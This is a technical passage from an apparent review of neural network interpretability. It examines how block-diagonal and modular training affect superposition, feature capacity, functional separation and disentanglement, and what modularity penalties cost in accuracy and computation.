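No one expects a layer to need that many. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, cite earlier work that found about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a large language model. They think that large models use at least hundreds of millions, and quite likely orders of magnitude more. Several hundred million features would still be less than 1% of the reduced number. If a layer doesn't reach the limit on directions before or after the division, lowering that limit creates no pressure for training to put fewer features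 on each neuron.

The saving for sparse autoencoders is also much smaller than exponential, because an autoencoder learns a chosen number of directions by gradient descent instead of searching through all possible ones. An autoencoder with $D$ features on $n$ neurons has about $2nD$ weights. Four separate ones, each with a quarter of the neurons and a quarter of the features, have a quarter of the weights in total. This useful saving also depends on each feature belonging to one block. If features cross blocks, the separate autoencoders would each find pieces of the same feature.

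### Features per neuron

How much superposition a layer needs depends on how many features it has per neuron. The argument below is simple arithmetic, not a published result.

Take eight features on four neurons, and divide both into two blocks. Each block has four features on two neurons, so there are still two features per neuron. Now suppose that both blocks need two of the eight features. For example, "the text is in French" might matter to a block that handles grammar and to one that handles place names. Each block then holds three features of its own and the two shared ones, which makes five on two neurons. In general, if all $k$ blocks need the same $c$ of the $F$ features, the number of features per neuron rises from $F/n$ to

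$$\frac{F+(k-1)c}{n}$$

If all four blocks in a layer need the same tenth of the features, the load rises by 30%. If every block needs every feature, as might happen when the blocks divide a shared vector, the load is four times as high.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a formula that connects this load to interference. When a linear readout recovers $F$ features from $n$ dimensions, the average squared interference (or cross-talk) between two features is at least

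$$\frac{F-n}{n(F-1)}$$

Multiplying by the number of other features, $F-1$, gives the smallest total for each feature, $F/n-1$. This total depends only on the number of features per neuron.

| Layout | Features per neuron | Smallest average squared cross-talk per pair | Smallest total per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight features on four neurons | 2 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Four on two, in each block | 2 | 0.33 | 1 |
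| Five on two, in each block | 2.5 | 0.38 | 1.5 |

Dividing the layer into blocks removes cross-talk between blocks but raises it within them. For equal blocks with no shared features, total cross-talk stays exactly the same. Sharing two features between blocks makes the total 50% higher.

The minimum is also a realistic estimate for a layer with no particular arrangement. Borobia and colleagues found that random directions came within 0.05% of it. The directions in 40 published decoder matrices were 0.6% to 20% above it, even with the best linear readout for each. The features of real networks may therefore interfere slightly more than random directions.

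### When the active features fall in one block

So far every pair of features has counted equally, but only active features cause interference. A second rough calculation, also not from any paper, estimates how blocks affect this interference. Suppose $s$ features with random directions are active with strength 1. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions have a squared overlap of $1/n$ on average, and the overlaps are as often negative as positive. The expected squared interference on another feature is therefore $s/n$.

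If the active features spread evenly over $k$ blocks, each block has $s/k$ of them in $n/k$ dimensions, so the expected squared interference is still $s/n$. If all $s$ fall in one block, it rises to $ks/n$ in that block, and the other blocks have no interference. The average over every feature in the layer stays at $s/n$, but the interference is concentrated in the block the network is using.

Concentration matters when a readout has a threshold, because the chance of a false detection rises much faster than the interference. For example, a layer might have 3,072 neurons and 100,000 features, 32 of them active, with a readout that reports a feature as present when its value exceeds 0.5.

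| Where the 32 active features fall | Typical interference | Expected false detections per input |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over four blocks, or in an undivided layer | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| All in one of four blocks | 0.20 | about 180 |

Doubling the typical interference raises false detections from about one per twenty inputs to about 180 per input. A network could avoid most of them by representing fewer features or using more neurons for each.

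This affects the kind of module researchers hope for, because a text about chemistry would activate many features of a chemistry module at once. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues placed features that activate together nearly at right angles to each other.

Dividing a layer can reduce interference if features that occur together are in different blocks. In the worst case, all the interference has the same sign, and an undivided layer with overlaps of about $1/\sqrt n$ has total interference of about $s/\sqrt n$. If the active features are spread evenly over $k$ blocks, overlaps within a block grow to about $\sqrt{k/n}$, but only $s/k$ features can affect any one feature, so the worst case falls to about $s/\sqrt{kn}$. However, features of the same topic would then be scattered over the blocks, and an interpreter would have to look in all of them.

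A similar question arises in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. *The Restricted Isometry Property for Random Block Diagonal Matrices* (Eftekhari, Yap et al., 2012) examines when matrices made of separate random blocks nearly preserve the length of every sparse signal, which guarantees that the signals can be recovered. The number of measurements required depends on the basis in which the signals are sparse. In the best case, block matrices do nearly as well as full random matrices, which have many more non-zero entries. These theorems concern designed matrices rather than trained networks, but they support the same conclusion, that how much blocks reduce the room for superposition depends on how the signals are arranged relative to the blocks.

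### Blocks that appear without modular training

Separate groups of features can also form in an undivided layer. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explained why by asking how a network divides its dimensions among features. If feature $i$ has direction $W_i$, its capacity is

$$C_i=\frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature at right angles to all the others has a whole dimension to itself and a capacity of 1. Two features pointing in opposite directions have a capacity of 1/2 each, and five arranged as a pentagon have 2/5 each. The capacities of all the features add up to at most the number of dimensions.

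Scherlis and colleagues proved that an arrangement of features that uses all the available capacity must consist of blocks. Each block is a group of features in its own subspace, at right angles to the others, so features interfere only with others in their group. An undivided layer of four neurons may therefore already hold its eight features in two separate planes, for example.

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found a related result for toy models. They studied the matrix $WW^\top$, which summarises how the feature directions together fill the space. When the features use up all the capacity, each feature collapses into a single eigenspace of this matrix, a subspace that the matrix stretches by the same factor in every direction.

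Unlike structural modules, these blocks need not line up with neurons. Rotating the whole arrangement leaves every capacity unchanged, so each of the two planes may involve all four neurons. Block weights can align the blocks with neurons by making the boundaries between groups of features match the boundaries between groups of neurons.

Aligning the blocks with neurons would make the layer easier to interpret, even though the amount of superposition stays the same. Scherlis and colleagues point out that many small blocks can be aligned so that each neuron mixes only a few features, while in one large block each neuron mixes many. If eight features share four neurons, a single neuron might respond to all eight. If the layer is split into two equal blocks aligned with the neurons, each neuron can respond to at most four. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that architecture might control block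 size, because their model always produced one large block and the model of Elhage and colleagues produced many small ones.

Fixed blocks also prevent a network from moving capacity to wherever it would lower the loss most, because, according to the theory, the capacities in each block must add up to that block's number of neurons.

The effect can be calculated in the model of Scherlis and colleagues, which has to output a weighted sum of the squares of its input features. When features are very rare, the best capacity for each feature that shares neurons is proportional to its weight, or importance. Suppose four features have importance 2, four have importance 1, and there are four neurons. An undivided layer gives the important features a capacity of 2/3 each and the others 1/3. If one block of two neurons holds all the important features and the other holds the rest, every feature gets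 1/2, and the loss from interference is 25% higher. If each block has two features of each kind, the loss doesn't change. Specialised modules can therefore waste capacity unless their sizes match the capacity their features need.

In the same model, whether sharing dimensions can lower the loss depends on the features' kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a feature's strength after scaling it to mean 0 and variance 1. When the kurtosis is 3 or less, the best network represents each feature fully or ignores it. Above 3, sharing can lower the loss. If a feature is zero when absent and uniformly distributed over a range centered on zero when present, its kurtosis is 1.8 divided by the probability that it is present, so it exceeds 3 when the feature is present less than 60% of the time. Dividing the weights into blocks does not change how rare the features are, so this reason for superposition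 remains.

### Computing new features

A layer also has to compute new features from old ones, and dividing its weights into blocks does lower the limit on how many it can compute. Adler and Shavit studied layers that compute many logical functions of pairs of features, such as "both of these are present". They proved that $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ new features, far fewer than the exponential number they can represent. The limit comes from the number of weights, which must hold enough information to specify every function.

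A layer divided into $k$ blocks has $1/k$ of the weights, so the limit falls by roughly a factor of $k$. If we ignore the constants that the theorem leaves open and take logarithms to base 2, an undivided layer of 3,072 neurons could compute about 265 features per neuron, and four blocks of 768 neurons could compute about 80 per neuron. The division cuts the limit by a factor of about three, compared with a factor of more than $10^{30}$ in the formula for directions. The remaining limit still allows a great deal of superposition. Shi and colleagues add that the theorem concerns an architecture able to compute any set of functions from a family. A single specialised function may need fewer weights.

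Blocks also prevent a layer from computing some functions. Eight features form 28 pairs, but if four are in each of two blocks, only 12 pairs lie within a block, and no neuron in the layer receives both features of the other 16. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a construction in which each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and switches on when at least two of them are present. Averaging the neurons connected to both features of a pair then shows whether both are present. A pair split between two blocks has no such neurons. The network must detect the pair in another layer, do without detecting it, or copy one of the features into both blocks, which increases the number of features per neuron.

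Functions of a single feature don't have this problem. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network used 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, with five to seven neurons per input. One could divide it into two blocks, each with 25 neurons and 50 inputs. If each input used five random neurons, two inputs would share half a neuron on average in the undivided network, and one neuron on average if they were in the same block. Each input would overlap with about half as many others but by twice as much, so its total overlap would barely change.

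How the neuron sets overlap also affects the loss. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the learned sets with designed ones that each had the same number of neurons, the loss was 1.67 times the trained network's. Rearranging the designed sets to reduce the overlaps between pairs lowered it to 1.12 times. Nobody seems to have trained the divided version of this network. That would be an easy test, because the features are known in advance and the undivided network already relies on superposition.

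### When blocks would reduce superposition

If a layer has more features than neurons, and each feature belongs to at least one block, at least one block must have more features than neurons. Some blocks can have few features and clean neurons, but others then have to hold more. For example, a layer with eight features and four neurons could have two features in one block of two neurons and six in the other. An uneven split might still be worthwhile if an interpreter cares mainly about the features in the clean block.

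Extra neurons can reduce superposition everywhere. Dividing a layer into $k$ blocks removes weights, which a designer can use to widen the layers instead. If the layers on both sides of the matrix become $\sqrt k$ times as wide, $k$ blocks have exactly as many weights as the original undivided matrix. With four blocks, the layers double in width, so eight features that had four neurons now have eight. Every feature could then have its own neuron, provided that the blocks didn't need to share features. The improvement would come from the extra width, which the blocks would allow without adding weights.

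Mixtures of experts use a version of this, because idle experts add width without adding computation for each token. They also switch off the features in the blocks a token doesn't use, which block weights alone cannot do. The toy mixtures of Chaudhari and colleagues had less superposition than ordinary networks and, unlike the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, did not jump suddenly into superposition as features became rarer. In the comparison of real language models by Herbst and colleagues, experts were also more consistent at representing concepts cleanly than ordinary layers, which failed to do so for some concepts. Neither result shows what block weights would do without a router.

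The network can also represent fewer features. It may drop those that would need connections between blocks, or those whose usefulness no longer outweighs the interference they cause within a block. Superposition would then fall because the network represents less, and the loss of accuracy would depend on how useful the dropped features were. A lower feature count in a modular network is therefore hard to interpret without comparing the network's accuracy with that of an undivided network of the same width.

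## When separate functions line up with separate neurons

In the theory of Scherlis and colleagues, a layer that isn't divided into modules can still keep its features in separate blocks that don't line up with its neurons. If an ordinary network separates its functions this way, a modular penalty only has to rotate the blocks until they match groups of neurons.

A training penalty can line up separate functions with separate neurons only if its value changes when the activations rotate. Suppose two neurons hold $0.8x-0.6y$ and $0.6x+0.8y$. Switching off either neuron damages both $x$ and $y$, although a rotation recovers each exactly. The squared weights add up to 2, the same as if one neuron held $x$ and the other held $y$, so an L2 penalty favors neither arrangement. The absolute weights add up to 2.8 instead of 2, so an L1 penalty favors giving $x$ and $y$ separate neurons.

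### Three levels of separation

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for separate functions in networks that nobody had trained to be modular. They multiply a layer's activations by a matrix $Q$ and divide the result into a part for function A, a part for function B and a remainder. What counts as a part depends on which matrices they allow:

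- If $Q$ can only reorder the neurons, each part is a group of neurons.
- If $Q$ can be any rotation, each part is a subspace at right angles to the others.
- If $Q$ can be any invertible matrix, within a limit on how unevenly it stretches the space, the subspaces can also meet at other angles.

Each level includes the ones above it. Two neurons that hold $x+0.8y$ and $0.6y$, for example, need the last level. The directions of $x$ and $y$ are not perpendicular, so no rotation gives each its own axis. But dividing the second neuron by 0.6 gives $y$, and subtracting 4/3 of the second neuron from the first gives $x$.

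The test at every level is a double dissociation, which neuropsychologists use to show that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. Removing part A must impair function A and spare B, and removing part B must do the reverse. One ablation isn't enough, because a function may suffer more simply by being more fragile. Saha and colleagues turn this into an index:

$$\mathrm{DDI}=\max\big(\min(\Delta^{\text{sel}}_1,\Delta^{\text{sel}}_2)-\max(\Delta^{\text{col}}_1,\Delta^{\text{col}}_2),\,0\big)$$

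Here $\Delta^{\text{sel}}$ is the drop in accuracy on the function that an ablation targets, and $\Delta^{\text{col}}$ is the drop on the other function. The index is the smaller of the two $\Delta^{\text{sel}}$ values minus the larger of the two $\Delta^{\text{col}}$ values.

Ten recurrent networks of 256 neurons learned to judge either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a context signal. The intact networks were right 87.2% of the time on both. Removing the motion subspace lowered motion accuracy to 50.8% and colour accuracy to 83.6%. Removing the colour subspace lowered colour accuracy to 55.8% and motion accuracy to 84.6%. Subtracting the larger side effect (3.6 points) from the smaller intended drop (31.4 points) gives an index of about 0.28 for these averages. That is a strong result, because guessing gives 50% accuracy and so the index could hardly exceed 0.37.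 Groups of neurons and rotated subspaces both scored near zero in these networks, whatever their size.

### Softplus and tanh networks

The clearest comparison between the levels comes from recurrent networks that Saha and colleagues trained on 11 cognitive tasks at once. From these, they chose the pair Anti and DM1 because the two tasks share no computation. Anti requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and DM1 requires reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks had softplus neurons, whose activation function is a smooth version of the ReLU that is always positive, and others had tanh neurons, whose values run from −1 to 1.

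| Level | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

An answer counts as correct if it falls within 36 degrees of the target, so random answers would be right a fifth of the time and the index can hardly exceed 0.8. The softplus networks therefore come close to perfect separation after a rotation, and most of that separation is already visible in the neurons. In the tanh networks, the separation isn't visible in the neurons, and a search for better groups of neurons raised the index only from 0.00 to 0.08.

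In the softplus networks, the linear level scored lower than the rotated level, even though the linear level includes every rotation. The search evidently doesn't always find the best subspaces, so a low score is weak evidence that no separation exists.

Selectivity was a poor guide to function. About 30% of the tanh neurons varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other, but switching off the groups chosen this way harmed the other task so much that the index was zero. This is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from class selectivity, the measure Ranka and colleagues used for topographic training.

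### Could the rotation have created the separation?

Saha and colleagues trained a rotation of 256 dimensions to make each subspace sufficient for its own task. The rotation has 32,640 free parameters, so training it might impose a division that the network does not have.

The researchers tested the separation on 500 held-out trials per task, removing a subspace from the running network at every time step and letting the network continue. The separation therefore can't be an accident of the trials used for the search. The reported index is still a best case, because they scored the current decomposition every 100 epochs by an estimate of its selective damage and kept the one with the highest score.

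They also tested cases where the method should fail. DM1 requires the same comparison as two of its variants, one that adds a delay and one that adds a context cue. For these pairs, the best index across all the linear settings was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. This is the most persuasive control because the tasks were real and the search was just as flexible.

The other controls used the motion and colour networks. The average index was 0.261 for the properly trained matrices, 0.0009 for random matrices with the same amount of stretching, and 0.010 for matrices trained on shuffled answers. Both low values are expected, because there is no reason for a random subspace to match a task and shuffled answers leave nothing to learn. The researchers did not repeat these two controls on the 11-task networks, so the evidence for the tanh result is the held-out trials and the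 failed task pairs.

The separated functions were not self-contained, either. Removing the remainder, which belongs to neither subspace, lowered both motion and colour accuracy to about 72%.

Saha and colleagues found similar separations in image and language models, between content and style and between syntax and meaning. In one image transformer, nearest neighbours in the style subspace were 16 times as likely to share an image's style as neighbours in the content subspace. For groups of neurons, the ratio was 1.1. These tests measure what information a subspace holds, but they don't remove the subspace to see whether the network relies on it. In the motion and colour networks, single directions accounted for about 77% of the variance in the strength of the motion and colour signals, yet removing them changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

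None of this measures superposition, as the researchers point out. Two subspaces can support two functions independently even if each represents more features than it has dimensions.

### When each neuron takes one source

The gap between softplus and tanh networks fits a theory of why some neurons respond to only one thing. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, start from two facts about brain cells, which are that firing rates cannot be negative and that activity uses energy. Their simplest theorem has the following conditions:

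- The factors $e_1,\dots,e_k$ are independent. Each has mean 0, the same variance, a minimum of $-a$ and a maximum of $a$.
- The neurons are linear in the factors, $z=Me+b$, and never negative.
- The neurons' variances add up to a fixed non-zero number, so the network cannot save energy by going silent.

Among all such representations, those with the lowest mean squared activity have at most one factor per neuron.

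The reason is the bias each neuron needs to stay non-negative. A neuron holding $0.8e_1-0.6e_2$ can fall as low as $-1.4a$, because independent factors sometimes reach opposite extremes together, so it needs a bias of $1.4a$. A neuron holding one factor needs only $a$. Suppose the factors are uniform between −1 and 1, so $a=1$ and each factor has a variance of 1/3. Two separate neurons then have a total mean squared activity of $2(1/3+1)$, or 2.67. The two rotated neurons from the start of this section have $2(1/3+1.96)$, or 4.59, which is 72% more. Without the rule against negative values, neither pair would need a bias and both totals would be 0.67.

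In a second theorem, the network receives only a mixture $x=De$ of the factors. The result still holds if the columns of $D$ are orthogonal and equally long, the neurons are non-negative and linear in the factors, a linear readout recovers $x$ exactly, and the squared readout weights have a fixed sum. The original version did not require the neurons to be linear in the factors and required only that the readout weights be finite. Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted the error, and the corrected paper includes a counterexample to the original.

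In simulations, linear networks trained on mixtures of six independent factors separated them into different neurons only when the researchers combined non-negativity with penalties on both activity and weights. A sparsity penalty did not separate the factors. In deep ReLU networks given a nonlinearly distorted mixture, only the later layers separated them.

### Range matters more than independence

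Real features are rarely independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, found the exact condition for any finite dataset. Their network has more neurons than sources (their word for factors), encodes the sources linearly in non-negative neurons and reconstructs them perfectly with a linear readout. It minimises the mean squared activity plus $\lambda$ times the sum of all squared weights. At the optimum, each neuron depends on at most one source if and only if

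$$\Big(\min_i\, w\cdot\bar s^{(i)}\Big)^2+\sum_{j\ne k}w_jw_k\langle\bar s_j\bar s_k\rangle\;>\;\sum_j\Big(w_j\min_i\bar s_j^{(i)}\Big)^2$$

for every mixture $w$. Here $\bar s^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th data point after subtracting each source's mean, and the angle brackets are averages over the data. Each source has its sign chosen so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. (The theorem covers all $w$, but a $w$ with a single non-zero entry describes an unmixed neuron, for which the two sides can be equal, so the strict inequality can only apply to real mixtures.)

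The first term is the squared bias that a mixed neuron needs, and the right-hand side is the sum of the squared biases of the separate neurons that could replace it. The middle term accounts for correlations between sources. If the inequality fails for even one mixture, the best network has some mixed neurons. The constant $\lambda$ does not appear, so the strength of the weight cost does not affect whether the inequality holds.

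Two small datasets show how much depends on the extremes. Each has two uncorrelated sources with mean 0. The table gives the total mean squared activity of two neurons.

| Data points | One source per neuron | Both neurons rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 3 | 2 |

In the first dataset, both sources can be at their minimum at the same time, so a mixed neuron needs a large bias. In the second, one source is always 0 when the other is at an extreme, so a mixed neuron needs a smaller bias. For $w=(1,1)$ in the second dataset, the left side of the inequality is 1 and the right side is 2.

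It follows that neurons separate the sources whenever the data include every combination of the sources' extreme values, even if the sources are strongly correlated. Dorrell and colleagues state this as a corollary that requires every combination only within each pair of sources, but that isn't enough for three sources. Suppose each source is +1 or −1 and the product of all three is always +1. Each pair then takes all four combinations, but the three sources together take only four of the eight possible. With one neuron per source, the mean squared activity summed over neurons is 6. With four neurons, each equal to 2 for one of the four possible inputs and 0 for the rest, that sum is 4 and the squared weights are the same, so the best network mixes the sources.

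The prediction also held in small ReLU networks with penalties on activity and weights. Dorrell and colleagues trained them to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in that region it was. Leaving out the extreme combinations of the two answers produced mixed neurons. Correlating the answers while keeping those combinations had less effect. Dorrell's group also extended the corner result to sources with several dimensions, such as an angle. This is closer to the goal of modular training, since each source then gets its own group of neurons.

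The theory assumes enough neurons for every source, so it cannot predict when superposition will appear. It covers only polysemantic neurons that come from a rotation or an accident. It also applies only loosely to the softplus and tanh networks. Tanh neurons can be negative, so they can mix sources without a bias, and Saha and colleagues' listed training settings don't include the penalty on activity that the theory requires.

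### How weight penalties differ

In the theory, penalizing squared weights only encourages different sources to have directions at right angles. Any rotation preserves those angles, so lining the directions up with neurons also requires the activity penalty and non-negativity.

An L1 penalty on weights comes closer to having the same effect as the activity cost. For independent factors between $-a$ and $a$, the bias a neuron needs is $a$ times the sum of its absolute incoming weights, so the activity cost acts like a penalty on the square of that sum. Both penalties favour one factor per neuron, as the aligned circles in Liu and colleagues' modular addition network suggest.

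The two penalties can favour different solutions when the data or the inputs change. In the second dataset of the table, the activity cost is lower for rotated neurons, but their absolute weights still add up to 2.8 instead of 2, because an L1 penalty does not depend on which combinations of sources occur. If the previous layer already holds a 45-degree mixture, copying it forward takes two weights of size 1, while undoing it takes four weights whose absolute values add up to 2.8. On that matrix alone, L1 favours keeping the mixture, while the activity cost favours undoing it if the sources are independent. Including the output weights may reverse the L1 result.

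Rotating the neurons within a group doesn't change the clusterability $C$ of Golechha and colleagues, because each block of the matrix keeps the same total squared weight. Rotations that mix neurons from different groups do change $C$. The penalty can therefore push functions into separate groups, but it doesn't push a group's features onto single neurons. The ordinary loss might, because of the ReLUs. None of the experiments with clusterability penalties described so far also penalized activity, so they don't show whether the two penalties would work together.

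### Counting the features inside a module

Even if each function had its own group of neurons, someone would still have to find out whether the group holds more features than it has neurons. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a way to estimate this for a whole layer. They train a sparse autoencoder on the layer and add up how strongly each autoencoder feature activates over many inputs. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total, the effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

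$$F=e^{-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i},\qquad \psi=\frac{F}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons. Four features with equal shares give $F=4$, while shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 3.6. A $\psi$ above 1 indicates superposition.

In 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into five neurons, the estimates correlated at 0.94 with values calculated from the models' weights. A simpler measure based on the size of the weights failed on the autoencoders.

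One could apply the same measure to each module by training a separate autoencoder on its neurons, though nobody seems to have tried this. Suppose a layer has 64 neurons in four equal groups and 128 equally active features. If each group has its own 32 features, every group has $\psi=2$, the same as the whole layer. If every feature is spread across all four groups, each group of 16 neurons partly represents all 128 features, and $\psi$ could reach 8, although an autoencoder would probably fail to separate so many. Randomly chosen groups of the same size would serve as a baseline. This would distinguish superposition within modules from functions that are still spread across every group, the two failures described in the opening section.

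The results would depend on the autoencoder's settings. Bereska and colleagues varied the size of the autoencoder and the strength of the L1 penalty that keeps its features sparse. At a strength of 0.1 or more, the feature count levelled off as the autoencoder grew. At 0.01 it kept rising, because the autoencoder split single features into several, and at 10 the features nearly disappeared. They recommend comparing only networks measured with identical settings. Modular training complicates this because it can change the size of the activations. Doubling the activations quadruples the autoencoder's squared error but only doubles its L1 penalty, so the same penalty strength constrains the features less. Rescaling each module's activations to a common size would help.

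The measure also gives little weight to rare features, which are the most likely to be in superposition. Suppose ten neurons represent ten common features that account for 99% of the total activation and a thousand rare features that share the other 1%. Then $F$ is about 11 and $\psi$ is about 1.1, which would suggest almost no superposition even though 1,010 features share ten neurons.

The measure also doesn't show whether single neurons are interpretable. It depends only on how strongly features activate, not on their directions, so rotating the features away from the neurons leaves $\psi$ unchanged.

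Bereska and colleagues interpret $F$ as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without loss, but fewer neurons can sometimes suffice. Two equally common features that never occur together have $F=2$, yet the single neuron $f_1-f_2$ from the opening section stores both without error. The researchers prefer to treat the counts as comparative. Their results for Pythia-70M support that caution, since they give the most crowded feed-forward layer 5,600 effective features in one place and 10,000 in another. That calculation also treats the 512 coordinates that the layer adds to the shared vector as its neurons, so a test of modules would need autoencoders trained on the neurons inside the block.

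A lower $\psi$, like any lower feature count, may also mean only that the network represents less. Dropout made Filan and colleagues' networks more clusterable. In small networks trained on logical puzzles, it reduced the number of effective features by up to half, and accuracy fell as well.

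## What modular training costs in accuracy and computation

Most modular training methods cost some accuracy, but researchers have measured the cost on very different tasks and mostly in small networks.

### The measured losses

In the table, percentages are accuracies and the other numbers are losses, where lower is better.

| Method | Task | Network | Baseline | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
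| Eigenvalue penalty (Filan and colleagues) | Digits, 7 by 7 pixels | 3 hidden layers of 64, about 12,000 weights | 95.7%, no penalty | 95.9% |
| Eigenvalue penalty and pruning | The same | The same, about 1,200 weights left | 93.4%, pruning only | 89.6% |
| Clustered starting weights | Full-size MNIST digits | 4 hidden layers of 256, about 400,000 weights | 98.0%, ordinary start | 97.9% |
| Wiring cost (Liu and colleagues) | MNIST digits | Small, fully connected | 98.5%, no penalty | 98.0% |
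| Wiring cost | Modular addition; permutations | Two hidden layers | 100%, no penalty | 100% |
| Wiring cost | Distance formula | Small, fully connected | 0.00012, no penalty | 0.0013 |
| Wiring cost | Inferring a multiplier | Two-layer transformer | 0.000072, no penalty | 0.00018 |
| Topographic penalty (Ranka and colleagues) | ImageNet-100 | ViT-S, 12 blocks | 61.2%, no penalty | 59.6% |
| Clusterability penalty (tested in the 2026 paper on sparse competition) | ImageNet-100 | Convolutional, with a layer of 512 neurons in four groups | 58.8%, no penalty | 57.7% |
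| Clusterability penalty (Golechha and colleagues) | Wikipedia text | GPT-2 small, 12 layers | The model's own performance during fine-tuning | No loss, up to a clusterability that differs by layer |

For GPT-2 small, Golechha and colleagues reported the highest clusterability $C$ each matrix reached, not an accuracy figure. They trained with the penalty until $C$ stopped rising or performance began to fall. In every layer except the first, the matrix leading into the neurons reached a higher $C$ than the matrix leading out of them. They tested the matrices independently, so the rest of the network could make up for each division, and the results don't show how dividing all the matrices at once would affect performance.

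### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Several of these tasks are too easy to reveal a loss of ability. In modular addition, the networks trained with and without the wiring cost both reached 100% accuracy, so a moderate loss would not have shown.

The eigenvalue penalty seems to preserve accuracy only while a network has weights to spare. Without pruning, the penalized network was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one. Pruning 90% of the weights lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 2.3 percentage points and the penalized network's by 6.3. After the same pruning, the larger MNIST networks' accuracy rose from 98.0% to 98.4%. Filan and colleagues' penalized networks became more clusterable than their shuffled copies only after pruning, so the gain in clusterability and the loss of accuracy appeared together.

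The choice of units can also make the effect on performance look larger or smaller than it is. The wiring cost lowered MNIST accuracy by only half a percentage point, but this meant a third more errors. The topographic penalty lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, which meant only 4% more errors because the ordinary network already misclassified 39% of the images. On the distance formula, the wiring cost made the loss 11 times as large, but the network still fitted the formula well because the error rose only from about 0.05% of the target's variance to about 0.5%.

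How much modular training hurts performance also depends on the baseline. Liu and colleagues' table compares training with the wiring penalty to training with no penalty, so the difference includes the effect of making the weights sparse. In their five-way comparison on a pair of formulas, the full method had a slightly higher loss than unpenalized training but a lower loss than a plain L1 penalty, so the layout did not worsen the loss relative to L1 in that test.

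The penalty's schedule may also have affected the results. For the formulas, Liu and colleagues raised the penalty tenfold for the middle half of training and then lowered it, which gave the surviving weights time to recover. For MNIST and the transformer, they kept raising it until the end. Some of the lost performance on those two tasks may come from useful weights that the penalty shrank, and further training without the penalty might restore it.

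Every figure also depends on the strength of the penalty. When the topographic penalty was a tenth as strong, accuracy was slightly above the baseline. Filan and colleagues chose the strength of their clustered start to balance performance against clusterability, so its negligible effect on performance partly reflects that choice.

Fine-tuning can hide how much the modularity penalty hurts performance. GPT-2 small had already learned to predict text, and ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia would normally improve its predictions there. If the penalty cancels that improvement, performance stays level. The loss on Wikipedia is also weak evidence of what the model has forgotten about other text. Golechha and colleagues did see performance get worse in Gemma, which is several times the size of GPT-2 small.

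Their CIFAR-10 result probably doesn't show how much the penalty reduces accuracy on new images either. They report that the penalized classifier exceeded 95% accuracy on every label, but it had only one convolutional layer, with 16 filters. Filan and colleagues' much larger VGG networks reached 86% to 91% on test images, so the 95% was probably measured on the training images.

### Computing the penalties

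Most of the penalties add little computation. Calculating $C$ for an $n$-by-$n$ matrix takes on the order of $n^2$ operations, because each weight is squared and added once. Passing one example through the matrix also takes $n^2$ multiplications, and Golechha and colleagues trained on 64 examples at a time, so the penalty should add a few percent at most.

The topographic penalty also adds little computation. A 16-by-24 sheet has 728 pairs of neighbours, and comparing 384 weights for each pair takes about 280,000 subtractions, roughly twice the number of weights in the matrix. The clustered start needs even less, since it changes the weights only once.

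Computing eigenvalues can take much more work. A method that finds every eigenvalue takes time proportional to the cube of the number of neurons. Filan and colleagues' small network had 251 neurons, including inputs and outputs, and their larger MNIST network had 1,818, so the calculation would take about 380 times as long for the larger one. But the penalty needs only three eigenvalues, and iterative methods can find a few by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector. Each multiplication takes about as much work as passing one example forward and backward through the network, so the penalty might be practical for larger networks than the one they tested.

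The wiring cost is a weighted L1 penalty and adds little computation. Liu and colleagues put the work for each round of swaps at order $nkL$, where $n$ is the number of neurons in a layer, $k$ the number of important neurons the method tries to move, and $L$ the number of layers, but this counts only the possible swaps. A simple program would also have to add up the weights of both neurons, which takes about $4n$ operations per swap. With $k=30$, one round would then take about as much work as passing 120 examples through the network. Since a round happens only once every 200 training steps, it should barely slow training.

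Nainani, however, found that swaps greatly lengthened training of his digit classifier and raised memory use to almost 1.5 times that of the other networks. He had expected the distance calculations to be responsible, but the swaps caused most of the increase. The amount of arithmetic doesn't explain this, so the slowdown may come from code that tries swaps one at a time instead of in parallel. Better code might remove much of the slowdown. But wider layers might require moving more neurons, and if $k$ grew in proportion to $n$, the work of swapping would grow faster than the work of training the network.

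Nainani also reports that the modularly trained network took 65.77 seconds to classify 500,000 images, compared with 64.65 seconds for the L1 network. He attributes the difference to the added training features, but leftover code or chance is a more likely cause, because swaps and distances are not used after training and networks of the same shape do the same number of multiplications.

Liu and colleagues ran all their experiments on a laptop processor in two hours or less, so their running times are little help in predicting those of large models. They leave language models to future work.

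Fixed blocks are the only design here that reduces computation directly. With $k$ equal blocks, a layer needs $1/k$ as many multiplications as a dense layer. A penalty doesn't reduce computation until someone deletes the weights between groups, because the computer still multiplies by weights that are close to zero.

### Sparse weights without modules

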